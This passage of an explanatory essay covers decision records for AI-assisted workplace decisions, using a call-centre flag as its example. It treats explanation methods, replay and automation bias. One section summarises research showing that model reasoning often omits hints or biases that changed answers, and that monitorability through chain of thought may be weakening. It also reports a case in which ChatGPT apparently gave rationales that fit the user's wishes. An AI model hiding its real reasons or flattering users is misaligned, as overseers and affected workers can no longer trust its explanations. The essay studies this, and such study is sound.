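- normative: why 9.0 minutes is a fair limit for somebody who mostly takes disputes
- actionable: how she can correct the figures or get a review
- institutional: who confirmed the flag, and who supervises that person

Some software can calculate how much each input contributed to a score, but that helps only with the factual part.

Credit scoring raises the same problem. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that a lender can't meet its duty to explain a decision just by telling the applicant that an AI system was involved. It cites European data protection guidelines under which people should be told which categories of data went into a profile, why those data are pertinent, and why the profile is relevant to the decision. A call centre's software can list the data behind a warning, but someone at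 the call centre has to explain why call length should count towards it.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses "justification" only for whether it is defensible to use a model at all, given everyone it may affect, and "contestability" for whether a particular decision was right. Developers and decision-making authorities bear the burden of proving that a model is reliable, while the person affected by a decision has to find the error in her own case.

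A call centre needs both sorts of reason, but in separate documents. The case for a limit of 9.0 minutes belongs in the decision record for the limit, and the record of each flag can refer to it. The reasons for warning one handler belong in her own record. If she has to find the error herself, that record must contain the facts she would need to look for it.

### Ten questions

Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what such a record must contain. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

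- explain why the decision came out as it did
- bound it, meaning work out what others may rely on it for, and for how long
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. Each question must pass a removal test, in which a record answers only the other nine. The question passes if the reader then loses at least one of the uses.

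| | Question | Uses that suffer without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did somebody assert, and who was it? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2 | Why was the matter not already settled? | explain, bound |
| 3 | What material did the decider use? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | explain, challenge |
| 5 | Which rule applied, and how? | explain, re-derive, challenge |
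| 6 | What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | all four |
| 7 | What does the result not establish? | bound |
| 8 | What must stay true for the result to hold? | bound, challenge |
| 9 | Can somebody repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | re-derive |
| 10 | On what grounds, and where, can somebody challenge it? | challenge |

The less obvious of these items are what a finding doesn't establish and the conditions it depends on. Suppose a manager choosing people for a better-paid team finds "flag confirmed" in a handler's file six months later. Without a note on what the flag doesn't establish, the manager may well read it as a finding that the handler is slow, or even careless. Brandes gives the example of a dataset label that reviewers have "accepted", which later users take to mean that the label is true. Similarly, if a result depends on the call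 types in the log, the rationale should include that condition, so that a reader can tell which decisions to reopen if the IT department later discovers that the log had them wrong.

The removal test shows that each of the ten questions is useful, given the four uses, but not that the ten are enough. Brandes wrote them with his own existing record format in mind, and he hasn't tested whether people who read such records review decisions better.

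The questions should arguably also cover how the decider treated other people in the same position and which alternatives the decider rejected. The Single Resolution Board lost because it had not told the employee how his merits compared with those of his colleagues, and Duke's decision was set aside because she had not considered keeping part of the programme. A supervisor can put the comparison under the fifth question, since treating like cases alike is part of applying a rule, but will probably leave it out if the form doesn't prompt for it.

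### Two rationales for one flag

In the handling-time case, assume that the call centre's policy tells supervisors to confirm a flag only if the handler's own way of working explains why she exceeded the limit. A confirmed flag can lead to a warning. A hurried supervisor might write:

> AHT above threshold, flag confirmed.

AHT means average handling time. The first half is true, but it is the only reasoning given. A supervisor who answered the ten questions in order might write the following. The case is invented, including the names and the figures for her colleagues.

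> 1. On 2 November 2026 the performance software flagged handler 4127 because her calls in October averaged 9.6 minutes and the limit is 9.0. I had to decide whether to confirm the flag.
> 2. Nobody disputes the average, but its cause was unclear. In September she averaged 7.2 minutes. Since 1 October a new routing policy has sent her more disputes.
> 3. I used the log of her calls for both months (800 in each) and the routing policy, and I spoke to her on 3 November. I did not listen to recordings or look at sentiment scores.
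> 4. I, R. Hale, team supervisor, made this decision myself on 4 November at 10:40.
> 5. Under version 3 of the flag policy, I confirm a flag only if the handler's own way of working explains the excess. Hers does not, because in both months she took 12 minutes per dispute and 6 per other call, while disputes rose from 20% to 60% of her calls. With September's mix of calls, she would have averaged 7.2 minutes in October. Of the 15 handlers under the new routing policy, 13 went over the limit, compared with one of the other 45.
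> 6. I dismiss the flag for October only.
> 7. The flag does not show that she slowed down. Dismissing it does not mean that her calls were good, or that 9.0 minutes is the right limit for anyone.
> 8. The result depends on the call types in the log. If those are wrong, someone should reopen this decision.
> 9. Anyone with the log can repeat the calculation, but not my conversation with her, which did not affect the result.
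> 10. Until 4 December she can ask the appeal manager, P. Osei, to correct the figures or this record. Questions about the limit go to the operations manager, who approved it.

A reviewer can do very different things with the two.

| Use | "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed" | The longer rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | sees that a number exceeded a limit, but not why that was enough | can follow each step from the average to the result |
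| Bound | can't tell whether the supervisor confirmed the figure or a fault in her work | knows that it covers one month and is no verdict on quality |
| Re-derive | can at most compare two numbers, after finding them elsewhere | can recalculate the 7.2 minutes from the log |
| Challenge | has no stated fact to dispute, and no name or deadline | can dispute the call types or figures with a named person by a set date |

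The outcomes also differ, probably because the supervisor had to find out why the average rose before writing down how the policy applied, and the reason was in the call log. A careless supervisor could still fill in all ten answers and make the wrong decision.

### A good record of a wrong decision

Brandes distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse. Conformance is whatever software can check without understanding the case, such as whether every required field is filled in and whether the dates are in a possible order. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to support all four uses, which only a reader can judge. Fidelity is whether the record is true. R. Hale could have written the longer rationale without opening the call log, and a reader couldn't tell from the text. Checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record, ideally a log that the supervisor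 doesn't control. Merits are whether the decision was right.

A record is sufficient if it is adequate and true, even if the decision in it is wrong. Suppose the supervisor had recorded the same facts, added "I did not recalculate the average for the new mix of calls", and confirmed the flag. The appeal manager could recalculate the average, apply the policy and reach the opposite result within minutes. With the short rationale, the same mistake might never be found. European law separates inadequate reasons from errors of substance for much the same purpose, since a court can find an error of substance only if it can examine the reasoning.

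Brandes constructed a fictional example of this from clinical trials. The rule was that a change to a trial's main outcome counts as material if it came after enrolment began. In the record, a system classed a change as material even though it came before the trial's planned start. The record included the rule and both dates, so a reader could find the mistake, but Brandes's checking software missed it because it doesn't apply the rule. A second fictional record passed every check and read well, but it falsely described reviewers as unanimous when they had split two to one over a label.

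To see what such software catches, Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 faulty copies, each with a single defect. The basic validator, which tests a record's structure, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which Brandes had emptied a field, removed a detail needed for that type of decision or broken a link between two parts. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields for the ten answers were empty. Three further checks caught the 113 defects that the validator missed.

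These numbers are not detection rates, because Brandes wrote the format, the records, the checks and the defects, and chose how many defects of each kind to include. The results therefore follow largely from the design, as he acknowledges. The exercise does prove that a record can pass validation and contain almost nothing. So if a vendor's dashboard shows that 100% of decision records are complete, the employer still knows very little about whether anyone could review them.

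### Length and boilerplate

An employer might object that nobody will write ten answers for every flag, and that supervisors who have to will start copying and pasting answers. There is some evidence of such pasting in a field where the law already requires reasons on a huge scale.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform that restricts somebody's content to give them a clear and specific statement of reasons. Platforms also submit statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. Brandes first compared the database's form with the ten questions. The form has room for full answers to four of them (the material, the decider, the rule and the result) and partial answers to two (the assertion, and what the result doesn't establish). It has no place for the other four, including the route of challenge, but that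 omission is less serious because the law requires the statement sent to the user to include this information.

Brandes then read 25 real statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch, chosen by going down a randomly ordered list. The form has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule. In 18 of the 25, no free text gave a reason. Most of those 18 restated the rule, described the process or named no rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

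The other seven passed on a fairly generous reading. Six of them gave a reason more specific than the rule, such as "Photo Quality Issue", but didn't describe what was wrong with the photo. Only the seventh, a notice that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use, passed on a stricter reading. Brandes had expected most of the statements to answer this question in full.

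The sample is tiny, and 23 of the 25 statements date from the same day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no second human coder. He adopted the stricter reading only after he had begun to read the statements, and the result depends heavily on that choice, since the count falls from seven to one. Still, even seven out of 25 is a poor result for statements that were required to be specific, and call-centre supervisors with a text box and a queue of flags would be under similar pressure.

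So the form should ask supervisors to write as little as possible. The longer rationale above is about 300 words, and software could supply perhaps half of them: the flag and its date, the two averages, the breakdown by call type, the version of the policy, the names and the deadline. Some of the limits can also be standard text, since an average never shows whether calls were good. The supervisor has to explain why there was doubt, what they looked at, how the rule applied to these calls, and anything unusual that the result leaves open. *Sytraval* supports leaving out whatever is plainly secondary.

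Writing the rationale also takes less time than checking the evidence. Listening to five of the disputes, at 12 minutes each, would have taken R. Hale an hour, and doing that for 40 flags a week would be a full-time job. The log was enough to settle this case, so skipping the recordings was reasonable, as long as Hale noted the omission in the record.

A simple way to detect boilerplate is to check whether the text would also fit somebody else's file. Brandes counted text as generic if it would apply equally well to any other decision of the same type that the same platform made on the same ground. "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed" would fit every confirmed flag, whereas "Disputes rose from 20% to 60% of her calls" would be false for most handlers. *Transparency and safeguards*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an employer's privacy policy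 that tells job applicants that screening "may be automated". The regulator considers this insufficient, and the wording is generic in the same way because it could be true of almost any employer.

Software can help by comparing many records. Brandes used such a comparison to discover that the sample records for his own format had identical text about challenges in all five areas they covered, so a dispute over a label had the same vague route as a software approval. Some text should be identical, such as the name and deadline when one appeal manager hears every appeal. Repetition is more suspicious in the explanation of how the rule applied. If a supervisor has used the same sentence there for 30 handlers, somebody should read those records. Rewording would defeat the comparison, and an AI system can reword endlessly, which is one of several difficulties with machine-written reasons.

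A slower test is to hide the result and give the rest of the record to another supervisor. If the second supervisor can't tell whether the first one confirmed the flag, the reasons are inadequate. If they confidently reach the opposite result, the decision should be reviewed again. Testing a few records a month would probably be enough to show which supervisors need help.

Rationales sometimes repeat because the cases really are alike. Thirteen experienced handlers went over the limit in October for the same reason, so thirteen careful rationales would look much the same. In that case, the decision about the limit is the one that needs a written rationale. The operations manager could set a separate limit for handlers who mostly take disputes, record the reasons once, and cite that record in one line for each dismissed flag.

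### What to tell the worker

The handler needs more than the result, though she doesn't need the whole record at first. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026), a set of demands from the British charity Privacy International, describes what she should get in unusually concrete terms. Privacy International wrote the demands with gig-economy platforms in mind but thinks they apply to any system that manages workers.

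The notice of each decision should include a label such as "fully automated" or "algorithm-supported". If people took part, it should identify who did what, when, and on what information. The reasons should be personal and in plain language. For example, a courier should learn how many deliveries the company expected on a given date and how many he made, not just that his deliveries were slow. The notice should also name the inputs that decided the outcome or would have changed it, and give contact details for a human who can review the decision. General facts about the algorithm and most of the standard text can go in a public register, with a link from the notice.

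Privacy International also wants workers to learn how common their score is. In the handling-time case, this may be the most useful fact. A handler who learns that 13 of the 15 people under the new routing policy went over the limit, compared with one of the other 45, hardly needs an expert to suspect the policy. But the proportion is not enough on its own. One of the charity's examples of poor practice is a text message telling a driver that he is now "high risk" for fraud and what percentage of workers are in that category, with no further reasons.

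The demands go beyond the ten questions in one respect, because the notice should help workers see what they could change to get a better outcome. That is sensible for a courier with an expired document, but it can backfire with a speed limit. The handler could have got down to exactly 9.0 minutes by cutting every dispute from 12 minutes to 11, and some of those customers might then have had to call again. What would have changed her result without any harm to customers was the mix of calls, which she doesn't control. An honest notice would tell her so:

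> The performance software flagged your October calls because they averaged 9.6 minutes, above the limit of 9.0. I have dismissed the flag. You spent as long on each kind of call as you did in September, but the new routing policy raised disputes from 20% to 60% of your calls. Of the 15 handlers under that policy, 13 went over the limit, compared with one of the other 45. I used your call log and our conversation on 3 November. If anything here looks wrong, you can write to P. Osei by 4 December.

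Most of this comes straight from the decision record, so it would take a minute or two to write. An employer may be tempted to leave out the figures about her colleagues, because all 15 handlers could use them to question the limit.

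## Can the AI system's own explanation serve as the rationale?

An AI system's explanation can support a rationale but can't replace one, because the software doesn't have the supervisor's reasons unless the supervisor enters them. When a rule is applied automatically, as in routing, an explanation shows how the rule worked in one case, but whoever approved the rule must give the reasons for having it. An explanation may also describe the system incorrectly, which is hard for a reviewer to notice.

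### How software produces explanations

Feature attributions divide the responsibility for an output among the inputs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular attribution methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One well-known method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a case and fits the results with a linear formula. Its coefficients are the attribution. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a reference case, changes one input at a time to its actual value, and measures how much the output changes. Each change in output can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

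Suppose software compares the handler in the running example with a quick colleague. In October, 60% of her calls were disputes, at 12 minutes each. Only 20% of the colleague's calls were disputes, at 10 minutes each. Both spend 6 minutes on each call of any other kind, so she averages 9.6 minutes per call and the colleague averages 6.8. There are two ways to get from the colleague's average to hers.

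| Order of changes | Effect of the share of disputes | Effect of the time per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| share first | 1.6 minutes (6.8 to 8.4) | 1.2 minutes (8.4 to 9.6) |
| time first | 2.4 minutes (7.2 to 9.6) | 0.4 minutes (6.8 to 7.2) |
| average of the two | 2.0 minutes | 0.8 minutes |

The software therefore attributes 2.0 minutes of the gap to the share of disputes and 0.8 to her speed. If it used her own September figures as the reference, it would attribute the whole 2.4-minute increase to the share of disputes and none to her speed. Both attributions are correct, but a supervisor who sees only "speed: 0.8 minutes" can't tell whom the software compared her with.

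The performance software in the running example uses only the handler's average call length and the limit, so an attribution would put her flag down entirely to average call length. That would be correct, but it would be the same for a handler who had slowed down by a third. Her flag is unfair because the call centre changed the routing and kept the old limit. Neither fact is an input to the software, so no attribution method could reveal them.

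A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Software can find one by altering the inputs until the output changes, usually looking for the smallest alteration that works. Here, most obviously, the handler would not have been flagged if her average had been 9.0 minutes or less. Shorter disputes, shorter calls of other kinds or a smaller share of disputes would each have lowered her average to that level. Someone has to specify which inputs may change and what counts as a small change. If they treat the mix of calls as fixed, the handler will learn only that shorter calls would have avoided the flag.

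A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences. It produces text one word or fragment at a time, each depending on the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, can therefore affect the answer, though the model may also use information it never mentions. Reasons written after the answer can't have affected it. In both cases, the explanation may be plausible without accurately describing what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

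### Attribution methods often disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one showing that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and the other that it had counted against it. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

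Work since 2022 has mostly explained the disagreement without removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, traces it to choices every method has to make, such as which reference case to use and what it means for an input to be absent. These choices matter most when inputs are related. If a model uses both the share of disputes and the time spent on dispute paperwork, changing only one may test the model on a month that could never happen. Methods that avoid such cases give different numbers from those that don't. The survey also cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable properties.

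So asking which attribution is correct is usually a mistake. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who reports an attribution to state its assumptions, and warn against reading it as cause and effect. Employers face a further problem, because someone defending a flag could try several methods and keep the one that makes the worker look worst. The call centre should therefore choose the method and the reference case before any dispute, and record both.

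### Written reasoning leaves things out

Written reasoning seems to be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which found that many of the properties that help overseers catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write, and describes both measures as imperfect proxies.

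The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful to monitors. But this research is mainly about detecting bad behaviour by AI systems. Reasoning could be good enough for that and still omit something a worker would need for an appeal.

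Experiments with hints provide more specific evidence. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. In an early study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), 498 questions and six types of hint. Across the five types that involved text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 53.9% when the hint was that a professor favoured the answer, and 35.5% when the hint was that the model itself had chosen that answer before. A call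 centre could easily supply hints like these by accident, for example if a supervisor mentions in a prompt that the operations manager already considers the handler slow, or that the system flagged her last month.

These percentages are rough. A second way of grading the same responses gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, or the model had changed. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance.

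A bigger problem for record-keeping is that the reasoning and the final answer often differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

| Where the text referred to the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| reasoning only | 55.4% |
| reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

An employer who stored only the answers would lose the reference to the hint in more than half of these cases. But employers can't always store the reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues vendors' features, says OpenAI's reasoning models give customers a summary of the reasoning, not the original. Some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. So a field labelled "reasoning" may contain a summary, which could leave out the sentence a reviewer needs.

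Exam questions also differ greatly from decisions about people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using pairs of applications that differed in one detail, and checked whether the reasoning cited that detail when the decision changed. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would probably have accepted it.

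The effects were small, typically three to five points in the hiring test, so most decisions would have been the same without them. The models also often cited the factors that influenced them. When a factor didn't qualify as a hidden bias, 83% of the time it was because the model had cited it. But a reviewer with a single file can't tell whether an uncited factor changed that decision. An employer can find out more by running the same kind of test on its own system, for instance by submitting identical call transcripts under different names.

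### Running the system again

A reviewer could also try a replay, which means running the system again on the same material to see whether it produces the same output. With a fixed limit this takes one line of arithmetic. With a language model, the call centre must have stored:

- the exact model version, since a product name can cover many versions
- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the supervisor never sees
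- any documents the system retrieved, as they read on that day
- the settings, such as the degree of randomness, the random seed and the limit on reasoning length
- the results of any other software that the model used, such as a search of the call log

Young's study is a reasonable example of this. Each record includes the model, question, reasoning, answer and time. Young published the prompts and code, and set the randomness to zero and fixed the seed where the provider supported this. The DeepSeek-R1 comparison may still have involved two versions of the model, because Young used an online service that may have updated it since the earlier study.

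Hosted models, which run on someone else's computers, always carry this risk. The vendor can change a model without changing its name, or retire it so that customers can no longer run it. In that case, even a perfect record of the inputs can't reproduce the output. An employer could avoid this by running an open-weight model and keeping a copy, but that takes money and skill. At a minimum, it should store the output as the supervisor saw it, so that a review doesn't depend on running the model again.

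When a replay is possible, it is worth repeating. If a model recommended a warning and ten replays produce six warnings and four dismissals, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, even if it was worded confidently. Ten warnings out of ten would show that the recommendation was stable, but it could still be wrong. If the prompt left out the change in routing, the model would probably make the same mistake every time.

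### Asking a chatbot for the reasons afterwards

Suppose the supervisor confirmed the flag with one click and the handler has now appealed. The supervisor's manager asks a chatbot to justify a warning for an average handling time (AHT) of 9.6 minutes against a limit of 9.0. It might well reply that "extended call durations indicate difficulty with call control and have affected service levels". This is a worse record than "AHT above threshold, flag confirmed", even though it sounds better, because nobody had looked at her call control or at service levels. An American court would disregard such a late reason from a public agency, but a busy appeal manager in a private company might believe it.

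The federal court ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) describes the large-scale use of machine-written grounds. In April 2025 the U.S. government terminated more than 1,400 grants to scholars and humanities organisations. Justin Fox, who worked for the government's cost-cutting team DOGE, had looked for additional grants to end by giving ChatGPT a short description of each one and asking whether it related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), with an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT labelled a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes as DEI, and its stated rationale merely summarised the project.

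McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have produced rationales to fit what the user seemed to want. That was speculation, but the question's wording did make a "yes" more likely. She found no evidence that the two men had meaningfully reviewed the rationales, and the government couldn't name one that Fox had rejected. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. She replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers "wholesale", so the answers were the government's own.

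The ruling doesn't make machine-drafted reasons unlawful. McMahon decided the case on freedom of speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority over the grants, none of which would normally apply to a private call centre. ChatGPT's answers also helped to select the grants, so the case isn't purely about reasons produced after a decision. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* concludes from the ruling that language models are tools that people can use prudently or imprudently.

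A prudent supervisor makes the decision, notes the reasons, and asks the chatbot only to put them into clear sentences. R. Hale, the supervisor in the longer rationale above, might have noted "disputes 20% to 60%, same time per call, 13 of 15 over limit, dismiss for October". A chatbot could turn this into a readable paragraph, which would help someone writing in a second language. Hale would then have to check that every statement in the draft comes from the notes or the log. Phrases such as "which indicates" need particular care, because they can add a conclusion that Hale never reached.

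The dated notes should stay in the record next to the final text. They help reviewers detect boilerplate, because they show an empty reason as it was before the chatbot reworded it.

If the chatbot has access to the call log, it may find a good reason that the supervisor missed, such as the change in the mix of calls. The supervisor should then reopen the case and make a new decision on that basis, without adding the reason to the old record.

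### Machine explanations can expose mistakes

Bad explanations can be useful because they give people something to object to. Michael McDonald, the acting head of the grant-making agency, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some of them identified no connection with DEI. He told Fox by email that there was no justification for cancelling those grants. Fox and his colleague rejected his recommendation. If McDonald had been given only a column of "yes", he would have had to study each project to make the same objection.

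Explanations can also help reviewers find faulty data quickly. Suppose another handler averages 9.6 minutes over 800 calls, but one of those calls is logged as 960 minutes because the line stayed open overnight. An explanation that ranks calls by their contribution to the average would put that call at the top. Without that call, the average is 8.4 minutes and there is no flag. A supervisor who listened to five calls at random would almost certainly miss it.

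Supervisors can also leave out what influenced them, sometimes without realising it, so it is unfair to compare machine explanations with perfectly candid human ones. Arcuschin and colleagues could test a model on thousands of pairs of nearly identical applications, whereas a supervisor would soon notice the test. An explanation of a simple rule, such as a limit on average call length, can be exact. That is a good reason to prefer simple rules for decisions that may lead to somebody losing pay or a job, if a more complex model isn't much more accurate.

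### What a record may claim

A decision record can include any of these explanations as long as its wording doesn't go beyond the evidence.

| Material | Acceptable wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| attribution | "Compared with her September figures, SHAP assigns the whole increase to the share of disputes." | "The software found that she was working normally." |
| counterfactual | "With the same software and limit, an average of 9.0 minutes or less would have raised no flag." | "She could have avoided the flag by working faster." |
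| model's reasoning | "The model returned this summary of its reasoning with its recommendation." | "The model recommended a warning for these reasons." |
| replay | "The same version made the same recommendation in ten of ten runs." | "The replay confirmed that the warning was justified." |
| drafted text | "A chatbot worded my notes of 4 November, and I checked the result against them." | "The AI assessed the case and gave the following reasons." |

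Under Brandes's ten questions, all of this is material the decider may have used. The supervisor must separately answer how the rule applied. For Hale, the attribution mattered because the outcome under the flag policy depends on whether the handler's own way of working explains the excess. If the policy had allowed warnings for any average above 9.0, the attribution would have been just as accurate but would not have been a reason to dismiss the flag.

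## How can a record show that a person really made the decision?

In the handling-time case, the event log ends with the supervisor selecting "confirm". This entry shows that somebody with the supervisor's login accepted the result, but not whether that person looked at anything except the flag. The entry would be the same whether the supervisor recalculated the average or just clicked "confirm" between two meetings. A signature on the warning letter would add little to this evidence.

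*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) introduced the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people serve only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". Its examples include Facebook's moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each item, and police officers who search air travellers picked out by software. In theory, officers can ignore the software's suggestions, but in practice they hardly can, because the police also use the searches to test the software.

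Organisations can have a legal motive for adding a nominal human check, because some rules cover only fully automated decisions and the check may be enough to escape them. Wagner later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that somebody may look over the result for "three to five seconds", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that courts and legislators have begun to respond. European courts have asked how much a human really contributed in cases about credit scores and about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A California law will require employers that rely primarily on an automated system's output to have a person corroborate it before they discipline or dismiss anyone.

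Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: the time a person has, their qualifications, how much liability they carry, the support they get, how far they must adapt to the system, their access to information, and their authority to change the result, which he says they should use regularly. A record can include most of these, but the last is harder to measure than it seems.

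### How well do people check machines?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can lead to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls commission and omission. A supervisor makes an error of commission by confirming a wrong flag, and an error of omission by relying on the absence of a flag and overlooking a handler who needs help.

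In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A related problem, complacency, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they often do for supervisors.

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very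 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to a hospital.

How often people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the type of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures presented as AI extractions from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for what counts to spot. The wrong flag in the handling-time case belongs with that last group, because its figures are correct and the supervisor has to notice that the flag policy doesn't support a warning.

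Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Unlike Dratsch's team, Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of early impressions. Seeing three correct or three wrong suggestions first had no meaningful effect on how people handled the other seven.

People may also follow advice that they don't rate highly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people job descriptions and sets of five résumés, and asked them to choose three candidates within four minutes. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice favoured the white candidates about half the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended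 only candidates from the other group. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Because the four candidates were about equally qualified, a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with any single choice and could have seen the bias only by comparing many.

Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the U.S. military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, whereas five of the nine had used online crowd workers with little stake in the result. Supervisors know the work, so they are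 probably more like the experts. But a wrong warning harms the handler far more than the supervisor, and in that respect a supervisor with 40 flags to clear is more like the crowd workers.

Human review can also work well with AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial in which 66 law students reviewed Los Angeles debt claims that the court had decided for the creditor by default. Students had up to ten minutes to check each case against seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, while the others also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file. Those with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but followed some. On six of the seven requirements they were also slightly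 more accurate than the AI alone, though the researchers didn't show that this difference was statistically significant.

The quotations are probably a large part of the reason, because they let a student check a recommendation against its source in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. For a performance flag, the equivalent of a quotation would be a link to the calls behind the average, sorted by type. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about instructions, that link would improve the supervisor's judgement more than a reminder to be careful.

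### What the record should hold

Six things would help a reviewer judge how much a person contributed.

| Field | Content for a performance flag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| what the decider saw | stored copy of the screen, including any recommendation | being on screen doesn't mean that anyone read it |
| evidence from outside the system | conversation with the handler, recordings, changes in routing | the supervisor may list it without using it |
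| time | when the supervisor opened and decided the flag, and how many others that day | misses work away from the screen |
| authority to refuse | the policy, and what happened after earlier overrides | pressure is often informal |
| first view | the supervisor's opinion before seeing the output, then the final decision | takes extra time |
| reasons | why the supervisor agreed or disagreed | can turn into boilerplate |

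Evidence from outside the software that raised the flag deserves the most weight. A supervisor who checks the flag on that software's dashboard will only see the same 9.6 minutes, which adds no information. The routing policy or a conversation with the handler could contradict the flag. The event log can confirm some of these checks, such as whether the supervisor opened the policy.

A written rule that lets a person override the AI is not enough to give them real authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding should not harm a person's career where an employer measures throughput. A call centre might permit overrides but still judge supervisors by how fast they clear flags, or a senior manager might reverse every decision to dismiss a flag. A reviewer could discover this from what happened to earlier overrides, so the audit trail should link to them.

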